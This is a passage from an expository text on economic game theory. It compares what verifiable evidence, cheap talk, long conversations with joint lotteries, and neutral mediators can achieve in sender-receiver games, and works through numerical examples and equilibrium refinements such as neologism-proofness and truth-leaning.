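Let W be a finite set of words. In the augmented game, type θ sends a pair (m, w), where m is a piece of evidence from M(θ) and w is any word in W. Every type can use every word, so only the evidence limits who can send a pair. The choice of word does not directly affect payoffs. Two pairs with the same evidence and different words are cheap-talk copies of each other. Gieczewski and Titova define copies as messages that exactly the same types can send, without referring to words. If W contains only one word, the augmented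 game is the original disclosure game. If no type can prove anything, the augmented game is a cheap-talk game.

### Why extra words never remove a payoff

Take any equilibrium of the disclosure game, with strategies σ and ρ and beliefs β. In the augmented game, let the sender choose evidence as before and then pick a word at random, with the same probabilities whatever the type. Let the receiver ignore the word. If W has k words, Bayes' rule gives

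β′(θ | m, w) = μ₀(θ) σ(m | θ)/k ÷ Σ μ₀(θ′) σ(m | θ′)/k = β(θ | m),

because k cancels. After evidence that no type sends, the receiver keeps the old belief whatever the word. This belief still respects the evidence, since the same types can send every copy. The receiver's old response therefore remains optimal, and the sender cannot gain by changing the word. The new equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as the old one.

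The argument fails for new evidence, such as a message {1} that only type 1 can send. The receiver cannot treat {1} as a copy of a vague message that types 1 and 2 share, so the two types stop pooling if type 1 prefers the action the receiver takes after seeing proof.

Disclosure and cheap talk together therefore support every payoff profile that disclosure supports alone, but not necessarily every profile that cheap talk supports alone. When reliable and unreliable machines are equally likely, the supplier in the earlier example earns 2 from cheap talk and 1.5 from disclosure. With both, it still earns 1.5, because every supplier with unreliable machines would use any wording that sold as many machines as proof does, just as they would use a single vague message.

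### Where words add almost nothing

Cheap talk cannot stop unravelling when every pool has a member that would rather prove its type, because rewording the pool's message does not change that member's incentive. Milgrom's comparison of averages also works for any set of messages, as long as the salesman can reveal all the data, so full revelation remains the only outcome in his model.

Cheap talk adds little for a different reason in games such as monopoly pricing, where no type gains by revealing itself. Under the assumptions of Ali and colleagues, disclosure alone can come close to every achievable payoff profile, and no communication game can support a profile outside that set. They conclude that adding cheap talk would produce "virtually the same set of supportable payoffs". At most, cheap talk could make it possible to reach a profile exactly when disclosure alone only approximates it.

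Cheap talk does not help in the earlier example where the buyer's value is either 1 or 2, even though disclosure alone falls short there. High-value buyers would all use the wordings of the vague message that gave them the best chance of paying 1, and there are too many of these buyers for the seller to be willing to charge 1 after every such wording.

### Words in place of costly proof

Cheap talk can be more useful when proof is costly. Eső and Galambos (2012), in *Disagreement and evidence production in strategic information transmission*, add costly evidence to Crawford and Sobel's model. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the sender's types still divide into intervals in equilibrium. In each interval, either all types send cheap-talk messages that lead to the same action, or every type proves exactly what it is.

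In the earlier example with quadratic losses and a bias of 0.1, we now let the sender prove its exact type, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. A sender who does so loses 0.11 in total, because the receiver's action is also 0.1 below the sender's ideal, which adds a loss of 0.01. If the sender can only prove its type or stay silent, types below about 0.463 stay silent and the others prove their type.

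When the sender can use two words, there is another equilibrium. Types below about 0.063 say "low", types between 0.063 and 0.527 say "middle", and higher types prove their type. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.0083 in both equilibria, but the sender's falls from 0.072 to 0.066, mainly because fewer types incur the loss from providing proof.

### Two types and two peaks

Even when proof is free and the sender can prove every true statement, cheap talk can make a large difference if there are few types. We can construct a game that shows this.

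The type θ is 0 or 1, with equal probability. The receiver chooses an estimate a from 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and gets −(a − θ)². If the receiver assigns probability p to type 1, the best estimate is the one closest to p. The sender gets 1 if the estimate is 1/4 or 3/4 and 0 otherwise, whatever the type. The sender's payoff, as a function of p, therefore has two flat peaks, one from 1/8 to 3/8 and the other from 5/8 to 7/8.

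With evidence alone, the sender gets 0 in every equilibrium. If the sender proves its type, the receiver estimates 0 or 1, and either estimate gives the sender 0. If the vague message {0, 1} gave the sender any chance of a positive payoff, both types would always send it. The receiver would then keep the prior belief and estimate 1/2, which also gives the sender 0.

Now suppose the sender can add a phrase to the vague message. Type 1 says "probably 1" with probability 3/4 and "probably 0" with probability 1/4, and type 0 does the reverse. After "probably 1", the receiver assigns probability 3/4 to type 1 and chooses 3/4. After "probably 0", the receiver chooses 1/4. Both phrases give the sender a payoff of 1, so each type is willing to randomise, and neither wants to offer proof. The receiver's payoff is −3/16, compared with −1/4 without any information.

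This equilibrium uses no evidence, so cheap talk alone also supports it. Cheap talk alone supports every payoff profile in this game that cheap talk and evidence support together. If the sender's payoff is positive, neither type uses evidence. If the payoff is zero, cheap talk can replace evidence because neither type gains by imitating the other.

Rich disclosure alone supports only payoff profiles in which the sender gets 0 and the receiver gets between −1/4 and 0. Cheap talk supports all of these and others. In monopoly pricing, by contrast, rich disclosure supports strictly more than cheap talk.

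The result does not contradict Ali and colleagues, since each type has probability one half. If the types had irrelevant details that the sender could prove, evidence could replace cheap talk. Suppose each type comes in four equally likely versions, a to d. Versions 1a, 1b, 1c and 0d can form one pool, and 0a, 0b, 0c and 1d the other. The receiver's beliefs are again 3/4 and 1/4, and the sender gets 1 without cheap talk or randomising. The receiver can attribute any other message to a single version, which gives the sender 0.

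Gieczewski and Titova describe how much words can help a sender with state-independent preferences. If a group of types all send a message that nobody else can send, the receiver forms one belief about the whole group. With copies of that message, the types can use different words to create several beliefs that average to that one. The highest common payoff they can reach is then the quasiconcave envelope at the group's average belief. Words do not help the prosecutor or the supplier, because this payoff is no higher than the payoff from pooling.

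Cheap talk can also fail to help when the envelope is higher. The think tank gains from cheap talk when it has no evidence, but once it can prove that reform 2 is good, it would reject the payoff of 1 that it gets from talk alone. Cheap talk helps in the two-peak game because both types get 0 from proof and would prefer a payoff of 1.

### A degree that does not identify the skill

Words can also help when evidence leaves an important question open. In Wu's main example, a worker applies to a firm that can offer a finance job, offer an accounting job or reject the application. The worker gets 2 from the finance job, 1 from the accounting job and 0 from rejection, regardless of skill. The firm gets 0 if it rejects the worker, and otherwise gets the following payoffs:

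| Worker's type | Prior probability | Firm's payoff, finance job | Firm's payoff, accounting job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 1/4 | 1 | −2 |
| Accountant | 1/4 | −2 | 1 |
| Unskilled | 1/2 | −2 | −2 |

If the firm believes a worker has the right skill for a job with probability q, its expected payoff from hiring is q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2, so it is willing to hire only if q is at least 2/3. Analysts and accountants hold the same degree, which unskilled workers lack. The degree proves that a worker is skilled but not in which field.

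With cheap talk alone, the firm rejects everyone and both players get 0, for the same reason as in the judge's game. To hire anyone, the firm would have to think the worker skilled with probability at least 2/3 after every message that workers send, but only half of all workers are skilled.

The degree alone doesn't get anyone hired either. The firm rejects workers who don't show it, because too many of them are unskilled. If showing the degree gave any chance of a job, every skilled worker would show it. The firm would then reject them too, because it would think the two skills equally likely, and one half is less than 2/3.

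Together, the degree and the words can get skilled workers hired:

- An analyst shows the degree and asks for the finance job.
- An accountant shows the degree and asks for each job half the time.
- When a worker with a degree asks for finance, the firm thinks they are an analyst with probability 2/3. It is indifferent between hiring and rejecting them, and hires them half the time.
- When a worker with a degree asks for accounting, the firm knows they are an accountant and hires them.

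Asking for finance gives the worker 2 × 1/2 = 1, and asking for accounting also gives 1, so the accountant is willing to randomise. An unskilled worker gets 0 because they can say the same words but cannot show the degree. Before the type is drawn, the worker's expected payoff is 1/2. The firm's is 1/8, all of it from the accountants who identify themselves.

No equilibrium of this game gives skilled workers more than 1. At least one message must leave the firm thinking that a worker with a degree is no more likely to be an analyst than an accountant. After that message, the firm never offers the finance job, so the worker gets at most 1.

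But skilled workers can get any lower payoff. Let s be any number from 0 to 1. Suppose each skilled worker asks for the job that matches their skill with probability 2/3 and for the other job with probability 1/3. After either request, the firm thinks the worker has the right skill with probability 2/3 and is indifferent about hiring them. If the firm grants finance requests with probability s/2 and accounting requests with probability s, each request is worth s to the worker. The firm gets 0 on average.

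| What the worker can use | Worker's best payoff | Firm's payoff in that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 0 | 0 |
| Degree alone | 0 | 0 |
| Degree and words | 1/2 | Up to 1/8 |
| Rich evidence | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Commitment | 9/8 | 0 |

If workers can prove their exact skill, analysts and accountants do so and get the matching jobs. Cheap talk partly makes up for the degree's lack of detail, but such proof would be better for both the worker and the firm. If the worker could commit to a disclosure policy, it could pool some unskilled types with analysts and others with accountants, leaving the firm just willing to hire in both cases.

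### One more certificate

Now suppose accountants also have a certificate that proves their skill. An accountant can show it and get the accounting job, so accountants get at least 1 in every equilibrium. This removes the equilibria in which all skilled workers get some s below 1, which adding cheap-talk messages could not do.

Accountants must now get 1, but analysts can still get 0, contrary to Wu's conclusion that both skilled types must get 1. Suppose accountants show their certificates and everyone else applies without documents. The firm hires the accountants and rejects the others, two-thirds of whom are unskilled. If someone unexpectedly shows only a degree, the firm may think the two skills equally likely and reject the applicant. The analyst therefore gains nothing by showing the degree.

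The analyst cannot get a payoff between 0 and 1. If the degree were worth less than 1 to an accountant, accountants would always use their certificates. In equilibrium, a firm that saw only a degree would then know the worker was an analyst and offer the finance job, making the degree worth 2.

In the equilibrium where both skilled types get 1, the certificate can also replace cheap talk. Accountants show the certificate half the time and only the degree the other half, which leaves the firm with the same beliefs as before.

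### Cheap talk inside each cell

These examples illustrate a theorem that Wu proves for senders with state-independent preferences and finitely many types. In every equilibrium, the types divide into cells, and the types in each cell communicate as if they were playing a cheap-talk game among themselves. Two types that send the same message get the same payoff from it, so we can put them in the same cell.

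The theorem uses g(θ), the payoff that type θ can guarantee itself with evidence. If θ proves that its type belongs to a certain set, its guaranteed payoff is the lowest it could get when the receiver responds optimally to some belief that puts all probability on that set. Then g(θ) is the highest guaranteed payoff across the sets θ can prove it belongs to. An accountant with only a degree has g = 0, because the firm may think the two skills equally likely, and the certificate raises g to 1.

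Wu proves that a collection of beliefs and sender payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when the beliefs average to the prior and the types can be divided into cells that meet three conditions:

1. Each belief concerns the types in only one cell, and all beliefs in a cell give the sender the same payoff, which must be possible when the receiver responds optimally.
2. This payoff is at least g(θ) for every type θ in the cell.
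3. If a type outside the cell can produce all the evidence that the types behind one of these beliefs have in common, that type's own cell pays at least as much.

The first condition describes a cheap-talk equilibrium within each cell. The second prevents a type from gaining by showing unexpected evidence, and the third prevents a type from gaining by mimicking another. To construct the equilibrium, Wu has the sender support each belief with the most precise evidence shared by all types in that belief's support. If several beliefs rest on the same evidence, the sender uses words to distinguish them. The receiver reacts to unexpected evidence with the belief and response that are worst for the sender.

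The theorem covers both extremes. If the sender has no evidence, every type can imitate every other, so all cells must give the sender the same payoff. With rich evidence, the sender can rule out every type outside the relevant group, so the third condition has no effect. Each type then only needs to get at least the payoff it would get by proving its exact type.

Another of Wu's examples shows why the third condition matters. The three types are now equally likely. In finance, an analyst is worth 2 to the firm and an accountant 0. In accounting, an accountant is worth 1 and an analyst 0. An unskilled worker is still worth −2 to the firm in either job. If the firm knew only that a worker was skilled, it would offer the finance job, since its expected payoff would be 1 from finance and 1/2 from accounting.

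Both skilled types would like the firm to know this and nothing more. But each has only a certificate for its own skill, so the only messages both can send are words without evidence, which unskilled workers can also send. The skilled types therefore cannot pool on a payoff of 2 while unskilled workers get 0. To do that, they would both need a document less informative than their certificates, such as a common degree.

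### Evidence that the sender can combine

Wu's theorem requires two assumptions about messages. The first, a rich language, is that there are infinitely many copies of every piece of evidence and of the message that proves nothing. This assumption is mild because the sender can show the same document and say different things about it. Gieczewski and Titova need only as many copies as there are types to reach the quasiconcave envelope.

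The second assumption is that the sender can combine evidence. If one message proves that the sender's type is in E, another proves that it is in F, and some type belongs to both sets, then some message must prove that the sender's type is in both. Wu calls this strong normality. The more common assumption, normality, requires only that each type can present all its evidence at once. Titova and Zhang point out that rich evidence is normal, since each type can prove exactly what it is. It is also strongly normal, because the sender can prove every true combination of statements.

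Suppose there are four types and the sender can prove {1}, {2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} or nothing. This evidence is normal because each type has a message that summarises all its evidence. Type 1 can prove {1}, for example, and type 3 has nothing more precise than {1, 2, 3}. The evidence is not strongly normal, though, because no message proves {1, 2}. If types 1 and 2 pool on {1, 2, 3}, type 3 can imitate them, and if they pool on {1, 2, 4}, type 4 can. They have no single most precise message in common, so Wu's mimicry condition does not determine which type to consider. Adding a message that proves {1, 2} would give them one.

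Sometimes a sender cannot combine evidence, perhaps because there is time to present only one document. Gieczewski and Titova characterise the equilibria of such games too, without assuming copies or normality. They order the groups of types by payoff. No type can send the messages used by a group with a higher payoff than its own, and no type has a reason to imitate a group with a lower one. Each type must also get at least what its best message would give it if the receiver responded to every message as skeptically as the evidence allows.

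One of their examples has three equally likely types and two documents, a and b. Type 1 has both documents but can show only one. Type 2 has only a, and type 3 has only b. If types 1 and 2 both show a, each gets 0.5, while type 3, the only type showing b, gets 0.9. Type 1 would then switch to b, so this is not an equilibrium.

If types 1 and 3 both show b, each gets 0.4, while type 2 shows a and gets 0. This is an equilibrium, since type 1 has no reason to switch and type 2 cannot show b. It is the only one, because the two documents never give type 1 the same payoff, however often it shows each one.

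## What several rounds of talk, or a mediator, can add

In every game so far, the sender speaks once and then the receiver acts. If the players can talk back and forth before the receiver acts, the order of their messages matters, because the sender can follow a hint with proof but cannot take proof back. The players can therefore start with cheap talk and let a coin toss decide whether the sender then offers proof.

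Forges and Koessler (2006), in *Long Persuasion Games*, study conversations with n rounds. Both players send a message at the same time in each round, and the receiver acts after the last one. The sender has rich evidence in every round, with several cheap-talk copies of each message.

### An example in which every type gains from delay

Their main example has two equally likely types and five actions, here called A to E. Let p be the probability the receiver assigns to type 1. Each cell gives the sender's payoff first.

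| Action | Type 1 | Type 2 | Best for the receiver when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 0 | 1, 10 | 0 to 1/5 |
| B | 3, 4 | 3, 9 | 1/5 to 2/5 |
| C | 0, 7 | 0, 7 | 2/5 to 3/5 |
| D | 4, 9 | 5, 4 | 3/5 to 4/5 |
| E | 2, 10 | 6, 0 | 4/5 to 1 |

Without communication, the receiver chooses C, which gives the sender 0. Cheap talk cannot change this, however long it lasts. For instance, if the receiver believed the sender, type 1 would claim to be type 2 to get A instead of E, and type 2 would claim to be type 1 to get E instead of A.

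One round of evidence supports two payoff profiles. In the first, both types prove what they are, so type 1 gets 2, type 2 gets 1 and the receiver gets 10. In the second, type 1 offers proof with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays silent, while type 2 always stays silent. After silence, p is 2/5, and the receiver chooses B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Each type then gets 2, and the receiver gets 7.5.

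With three rounds, both types can get 3:

1. The sender says "probably 1" or "probably 2". Each type names itself with probability 3/4, so p becomes 3/4 or 1/4.
2. After "probably 2", the receiver will choose B. After "probably 1", the players toss a fair coin together.
3. If the coin lands heads, the receiver chooses D. If it lands tails, the sender proves its type, and the receiver chooses E for type 1 or A for type 2. If the sender refuses, the receiver chooses C.

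After "probably 2", each type gets 3 from B. After "probably 1", type 1 gets 4 or 2 with equal probability, and type 2 gets 5 or 1, so both again expect 3 and are willing to randomise. A sender who refused to offer proof after tails would get 0, because the receiver would choose C. C is optimal for him if he believes after a refusal that the two types are equally likely. The receiver's expected payoff in this equilibrium is about 8.31, more than in the second one-round equilibrium but less than under full revelation.

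In a one-round game, a type offers proof only if no other message would give it a higher payoff. Here the sender gets only 2 or 1 by offering proof, but it accepts the risk of having to do so because it is equally likely to get 4 or 5 instead. If the sender proved its type at the start, the receiver would know the type and would not choose D.

Neither player can be trusted to toss the coin alone, because both types of sender want heads and the receiver wants tails, which gives him 10 instead of 7.75. They can instead use a joint lottery. Each player picks 0 or 1 at random, both announce their numbers at the same time, and the result is heads if the numbers match. As long as one player picks each number with probability one half, the other cannot change the odds.

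### Beliefs and payoffs that change by turns

We can follow the conversation by recording the receiver's belief and what each type of sender expects at each point:

| Point in the conversation | p | Type 1 expects | Type 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| After "probably 2" | 1/4 | 3 | 3 |
| After "probably 1" | 3/4 | 3 | 3 |
| "Probably 1", then heads | 3/4 | 4 | 5 |
| "Probably 1", then tails | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |
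| Tails, then proof of type 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Tails, then proof of type 2 | 0 | – | 1 |

The sender's messages change the receiver's belief about the sender's type. They don't change the sender's expected payoff, because a type that uses two messages must expect the same payoff from both. The coin in the lottery carries no information about the type, so it changes the payoffs and leaves the belief as it was.

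Forges and Koessler use these two kinds of step to describe all equilibrium payoffs. They start with the points at which the receiver acts without further communication, recording the belief, each sender type's payoff and the receiver's payoff. They then average points that have the same sender payoffs but different beliefs, which corresponds to a message from the sender. One such step gives every equilibrium payoff of the one-round game. Next they average points that have the same belief but different payoffs, which corresponds to a joint lottery. Alternating the two steps gives every payoff that conversations of finite length can support, provided the players can run lotteries with any probabilities. In each equilibrium, play follows a path called a dimartingale, on which the current values always equal the average of the possible next values, and beliefs and sender payoffs change alternately.

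Because the sender can offer unexpected evidence, a further condition must hold at every point on the path. For each set X of types that are still possible, the receiver must have a response that is optimal for some belief over X and gives no type in X more than it currently expects. This is the skeptical response to a proof that the type is in X. In the example, type 1 must therefore always expect at least 2 and type 2 at least 1.

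The sender payoffs that conversations can support, listed as (type 1, type 2), then form a triangle with corners (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). One round supports only the first two corners. A joint lottery before that round adds the line between them, and delayed proof adds the rest of the triangle. Going beyond this pattern of message, lottery and proof adds no further payoffs in this example.

With several rounds, equilibrium also requires that the receiver's own messages not affect his beliefs about the type. Forges and Koessler show why with an example in which all three types get 3 if nobody reveals anything. After a proof that the type is 1 or 2, the receiver's best response gives at least one of those types more than 3, whatever he believes. But if he could toss a coin and believe "probably type 1" after heads and "probably type 2" after tails, his responses would give each type only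 2.5 on average, which would deter the proof.

### Long conversations without evidence

In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) had already characterised the equilibrium payoffs of conversations without evidence in two-player games where one side is better informed. They too found that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message. Joint lotteries go back to 1968 work on repeated games by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns, as Forges (2019) recounts in *Games with incomplete information*. Forges also describes a job-market game in which every type of candidate gains from a conversation that always ends but has no deadline fixed in advance.

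In Crawford and Sobel's uniform example, a single message conveys nothing when the sender's bias b is above 1/4. Krishna and Morgan showed in 2004 that a longer conversation with a joint lottery can still convey something when b is between 1/4 and about 0.354. At b = 0.1, the receiver's expected loss is about 0.0308 in the best one-round equilibrium. Even an ideal neutral mediator cannot lower it below b(1 − b)/3, or 0.03, by a formula that *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) takes from Goltsman and colleagues. They also proved that a conversation without a mediator can reach this minimum if b is at most 1/8. With evidence, the types still unravel and the loss is 0, however many rounds there are.

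Evidence changes Aumann and Hart's characterisation in two ways. With cheap talk, a type that the receiver has ruled out could still have sent the message, so the resulting action must not give that type more than its equilibrium payoff. In the example with five actions, words alone cannot convince the receiver that the sender is type 1, because the receiver would then choose E and type 2 could get 6 by using the same words. Evidence removes this restriction, because type 2 cannot imitate a proof. But each type's minimum payoff must now be checked throughout the conversation, since proof may already have eliminated some types by the end. With cheap talk, checking at the end is enough, because the condition then holds at every earlier point too.

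Evidence can also rule out cheap-talk outcomes, as in the one-round game. Forges and Koessler note that, as a result, the set of payoffs that long cheap talk supports need not contain the set that long conversations with evidence support, or be contained in it. Under Nash equilibrium, evidence would preserve every cheap-talk payoff, because the receiver could threaten to ignore unexpected proof.

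### A mediator who receives the evidence

A mediator is a neutral third party who receives the sender's message and evidence in private and recommends an action to the receiver. The mediator follows a rule that both players know and that may be random. *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types* (Forges and Koessler 2003, published in 2005) studies mediation in games where players can prove some of what they know. Mediated cheap talk is the special case in which nobody can prove anything.

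With one sender, one receiver and rich evidence, the sender can simply prove its type to the mediator. Let q(a | θ) be the probability that the mediator then recommends action a, and let y(a) be the probability of that recommendation if the sender does not prove its type. The receiver must be willing to follow each recommendation, and every type θ must be willing to offer proof:

Σ q(a | θ) u_S(a, θ) ≥ Σ y(a) u_S(a, θ),

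where both sums run over all actions. Without evidence, each type could also claim to be any other type θ′, so the inequality would have to hold with q(a | θ′) in place of y(a) for every θ′. With evidence, it is enough to deter silence.

Mediation also sets an upper limit on what direct conversation can achieve. In any equilibrium of a conversation, each type must get at least what the receiver's response to silence would give it, because it could have stayed silent throughout. If the sender proves its type, a mediator can recommend actions with the same probabilities as in the conversation for that type. Otherwise, it can recommend the response to silence. Each type then does at least as well by proving its type as by staying silent, so the mediator can reproduce the payoffs of any conversation. Mediated payoffs still cannot exceed the common upper bound, the commitment payoff.

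In the example with five actions, the best mediated equilibrium for the sender reaches that bound. If the sender proves that it is type 1, the mediator recommends D with probability 9/10 and B with probability 1/10. If it proves that it is type 2, the mediator recommends D with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. If it proves neither, the mediator recommends C. The receiver's belief p is 3/5 after D and 1/5 after B, so both recommendations are optimal, though he is indifferent between two actions each time.

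| Communication | Type 1 | Type 2 | Sender's expected payoff | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, with or without a mediator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| One round with evidence, full revelation | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| One round with evidence, partial revelation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Three rounds with evidence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.31 |
| Mediator with evidence, best for the sender | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.05 | 7.25 |

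### When a mediator can replace commitment

*Mediated Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows when a mediator can support every outcome that the receiver would be willing to follow, whatever the receiver's preferences. If the sender's payoff depends only on the action, the mediator can do this exactly when each type has a message that no other type can send. The mediator responds to any other message with the action the sender likes least among those the outcome uses. If the sender's payoff also depends on the type, it is also necessary that no two types rank any pair of actions in opposite ways. In the example with five actions, the types rank A and E in opposite ways, but the mediator can still reach the commitment payoff because both types like C least.

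With a mediator, the prosecutor from the first example can also reach the commitment payoff of 0.6. Once the prosecutor proves guilt or innocence, the mediator recommends conviction with the same probabilities as under commitment. Without proof, the mediator recommends acquittal, so even a prosecutor with an innocent defendant is willing to prove innocence.

Direct conversation of any length would still give the prosecutor only 0.3. If there were any chance of convicting an innocent defendant, every prosecutor with an innocent defendant would keep the conversation on a path where conviction remained possible. On at least one such path, the judge's belief in guilt would never rise above 0.3, so the judge would acquit.

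This gain depends on the evidence. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz prove in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) that if the receiver has only two actions and nobody has evidence, a mediator cannot raise either player's best payoff above what long cheap talk achieves. With three actions, a mediator can help both players even without evidence. In one of their examples, the players always want different actions, and the mediator chooses between their preferred actions with equal probability. Each player gets a payoff of 1/2, which is more than in any equilibrium of direct conversation.

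Whitmeyer and Zhang assume that the sender can show evidence only to the mediator. The assumption matters in the earlier supplier example because a supplier with reliable machines would rather show the proof directly to the customer than accept the commitment outcome. If the supplier can bypass the mediator, its best mediated payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25, the same as with provable labels. The prosecutor has no reason to bypass the mediator, since a guilty defendant is always convicted and direct proof of innocence leads to acquittal.

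A mediator can also help when the evidence is coarse. Whitmeyer and Zhang show when a mediator can support an outcome that the receiver is willing to follow. Under a condition on the available messages, a mediator can do so if and only if the evidence can separate types with higher expected payoffs from those with lower ones. This means that, for any payoff c, each type that expects at least c must have a message that no type expecting less than c can send.

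Consider the job applicants whose degree proves that they are skilled but not in which field. The condition on messages holds if they can add words to the degree, and the theorem then requires analysts and accountants to get the same payoff, at least as high as that of unskilled workers. The worker's best expected payoff is 3/4, compared with 1/2 without a mediator. One way to achieve it is for the mediator to make these recommendations:

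| Worker's type | Finance job | Accounting job | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Accountant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unskilled | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |

Analysts and accountants both get a payoff of 1, so neither gains by imitating the other. Unskilled workers get only 1/2, but they cannot imitate them because they cannot show the degree. After either job recommendation, the firm thinks the worker has the right skill with probability 2/3, which is just enough for it to hire. The firm gains nothing on average, whereas it could get up to 1/8 in the worker's best equilibrium under direct communication.

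Achim (2011), in *Unmediated communication with partially verifiable types*, proves that five or more players who can encrypt their evidence can achieve every mediated outcome by talking directly. Without encryption, direct communication generally supports strictly fewer outcomes than a mediator does, however many players there are.

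## How the choice among equilibria changes the comparison

In the judge's game with a prior probability of guilt of 0.6, disclosure supports the payoffs (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), while cheap talk supports only the first. But the players will reach only one of the two disclosure outcomes, and it may be the second, which cheap talk does not support.

Many disclosure equilibria also depend on the receiver being skeptical of messages that no type sends, even if the receiver has no good reason to be. Game theorists have proposed several refinements, which are tests that rule out implausible reactions. Applying them can change whether disclosure or cheap talk supports more payoffs.

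### Unexpected statements that the receiver should believe

Joseph Farrell proposed one such test in 1993, in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*. He assumed that the players share a language, so the receiver understands an unexpected statement and only has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose type θ gets U(θ) in some equilibrium, and the sender unexpectedly says "my type is in K". Let a_R(K) be the receiver's best action if he believes this and otherwise keeps his prior. The statement is credible if

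u_S(a_R(K), θ) > U(θ) for every θ in K, and

u_S(a_R(K), θ) ≤ U(θ) for every θ outside K.

A neologism, or unexpected statement, is credible if the sender types that gain from being believed are exactly those for which the statement is true. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if the sender has no credible neologism.

Rich evidence makes the second condition unnecessary, because types outside K cannot prove that they are in K. More statements are therefore credible with evidence than without it, so an equilibrium that passes the test under cheap talk may fail it under disclosure.

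Ryan and Vaithianathan (2011), in *Verifiability and neologism-proofness in a Sender-Receiver game*, show that requiring equilibria to be neologism-proof can reverse the comparison. They first prove that if full revelation is an equilibrium under cheap talk, it is also one when messages are verifiable. In a fully revealing cheap-talk equilibrium, no sender type prefers the receiver's response to another type over his response to its own. With evidence, the receiver can therefore attribute a vague message to any type that could have sent it, and no type gains by being vague. However, the paper also constructs an example in which full revelation is neologism-proof under cheap talk but not under verifiable disclosure.

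The following game, constructed for this comparison, has the same property. A worker is suited to design, sales or repair, with equal probability, and only the worker knows which. The manager can assign the worker to any of these jobs or to a well-paid post that combines design and sales.

| Assignment | Worker's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The job that suits the worker | 1 | 3 |
| Either of the other two jobs | 0 | 0 |
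| Combined post, worker suited to design or sales | 2 | 2 |
| Combined post, worker suited to repair | 2 | −2 |

Full revelation is a cheap-talk equilibrium because workers who tell the truth get 1 and those who lie get 0. It is also neologism-proof. If the manager believed the statement "I am suited to design or sales", the manager would offer the combined post. But repair workers want that post too and would make the same statement, so it is not credible. No other statement would lead the manager to offer the combined post.

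With evidence, design and sales workers can prove that they are not repair workers. Both then get 2 instead of 1, so full revelation fails the test. The equilibrium in which design and sales workers pool, while repair workers prove their type, passes it. Compared with full revelation, the worker's expected payoff rises from 1 to 5/3 and the manager's falls from 3 to 7/3. If the players settle on these equilibria, the manager does better when the worker can't prove anything.

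The test can also favour evidence. In Crawford and Sobel's example with a bias of 0.1, no cheap-talk equilibrium passes. In the two-interval equilibrium, the receiver chooses 0.65 after "high". He would choose about 0.817 if he believed the statement "my type is above 0.633". Exactly the types above 0.633 prefer this action to 0.65, so the statement is credible and the equilibrium fails. The statement "my type is above 0.533" rules out babbling in the same way. Under rich disclosure, full revelation passes, because every pool includes a type that would rather reveal itself.

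### A slight preference for the whole truth

Another test gives the sender a small reason to be honest. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) studies senders who hold pieces of evidence and always want a higher reward. The receiver wants the reward to match the sender's value. Senders can show all their evidence or imitate a type that has less.

Hart and colleagues change the game slightly by giving the sender a tiny bonus for revealing the whole truth and requiring each type to do so with at least a tiny probability. An equilibrium of the original game is truth-leaning if it is a limit of equilibria of these changed games as the bonuses and probabilities shrink to zero. This is essentially equivalent to two conditions:

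- If the whole truth is among a type's best messages, that type reveals it.
- If the receiver sees evidence that no type was expected to show, he takes it at face value and assumes that the sender has nothing else.

In one of their examples, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean, who wants to pay what the professor is worth. The professor may have good news (such as an accepted paper), bad news (such as a rejected one), or both.

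| Professor's evidence | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60 |
| Bad news only | 25% | 30 |
| Good news only | 20% | 102 |
| Good and bad news | 5% | 42 |

In one equilibrium, professors with good news show it and hide any bad news. The dean pays them their average value of 90 and pays everyone else 50. In another, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. The second equilibrium requires the dean to assume that a professor who unexpectedly showed good news would probably be hiding bad news.

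The second equilibrium is not truth-leaning, because a dean who took good news at face value would pay 102 for it, and professors with good news would then show it. The first equilibrium has the only truth-leaning outcome. Both equilibria give the professor 60 on average, but the dean's expected squared error is 294 in the first and 594 in the second. Cheap talk supports only a salary of 60 for everyone, so requiring truth-leaning leaves disclosure and cheap talk with no outcome in common.

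Hart and colleagues prove that games of this kind have a unique truth-leaning outcome, which is also the best outcome the receiver could get by committing in advance to a reward for each message. If one type imitates another in a truth-leaning equilibrium, the imitated type must be more valuable. To separate them, the receiver would have to give the less valuable type a higher reward, which he doesn't want to do.

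The same bonus changes the comparison in the judge's game when the probability of guilt is 0.6. If every prosecutor is vague, a prosecutor with a guilty defendant gets 1 but could get 1 plus the bonus by proving guilt. Prosecutors who can prove guilt therefore do so, and the judge acquits the other defendants. The only remaining equilibrium payoffs are (0.6, 1), so the prosecutor is worse off with evidence than with words alone.

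Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, applies the test to hedge fund managers who can cut the early weeks from the trading record they show investors. In one equilibrium, managers never show anything, because investors would assume that many weeks of low returns had been cut from any record they saw. Truth-leaning rules out this assumption, and managers then sometimes show early low returns that they could have cut. They do so because, if every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of silence that managers with only slightly poor records would rather show everything.

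*Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) points out that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the receiver has only finitely many actions, so truth-leaning does not always yield a prediction.

### Truth-leaning in monopoly pricing

Ali and colleagues prove that in monopoly pricing, truth-leaning rules out all inefficient outcomes but almost no efficient ones. The good costs nothing to supply, so an outcome is efficient if every buyer gets it.

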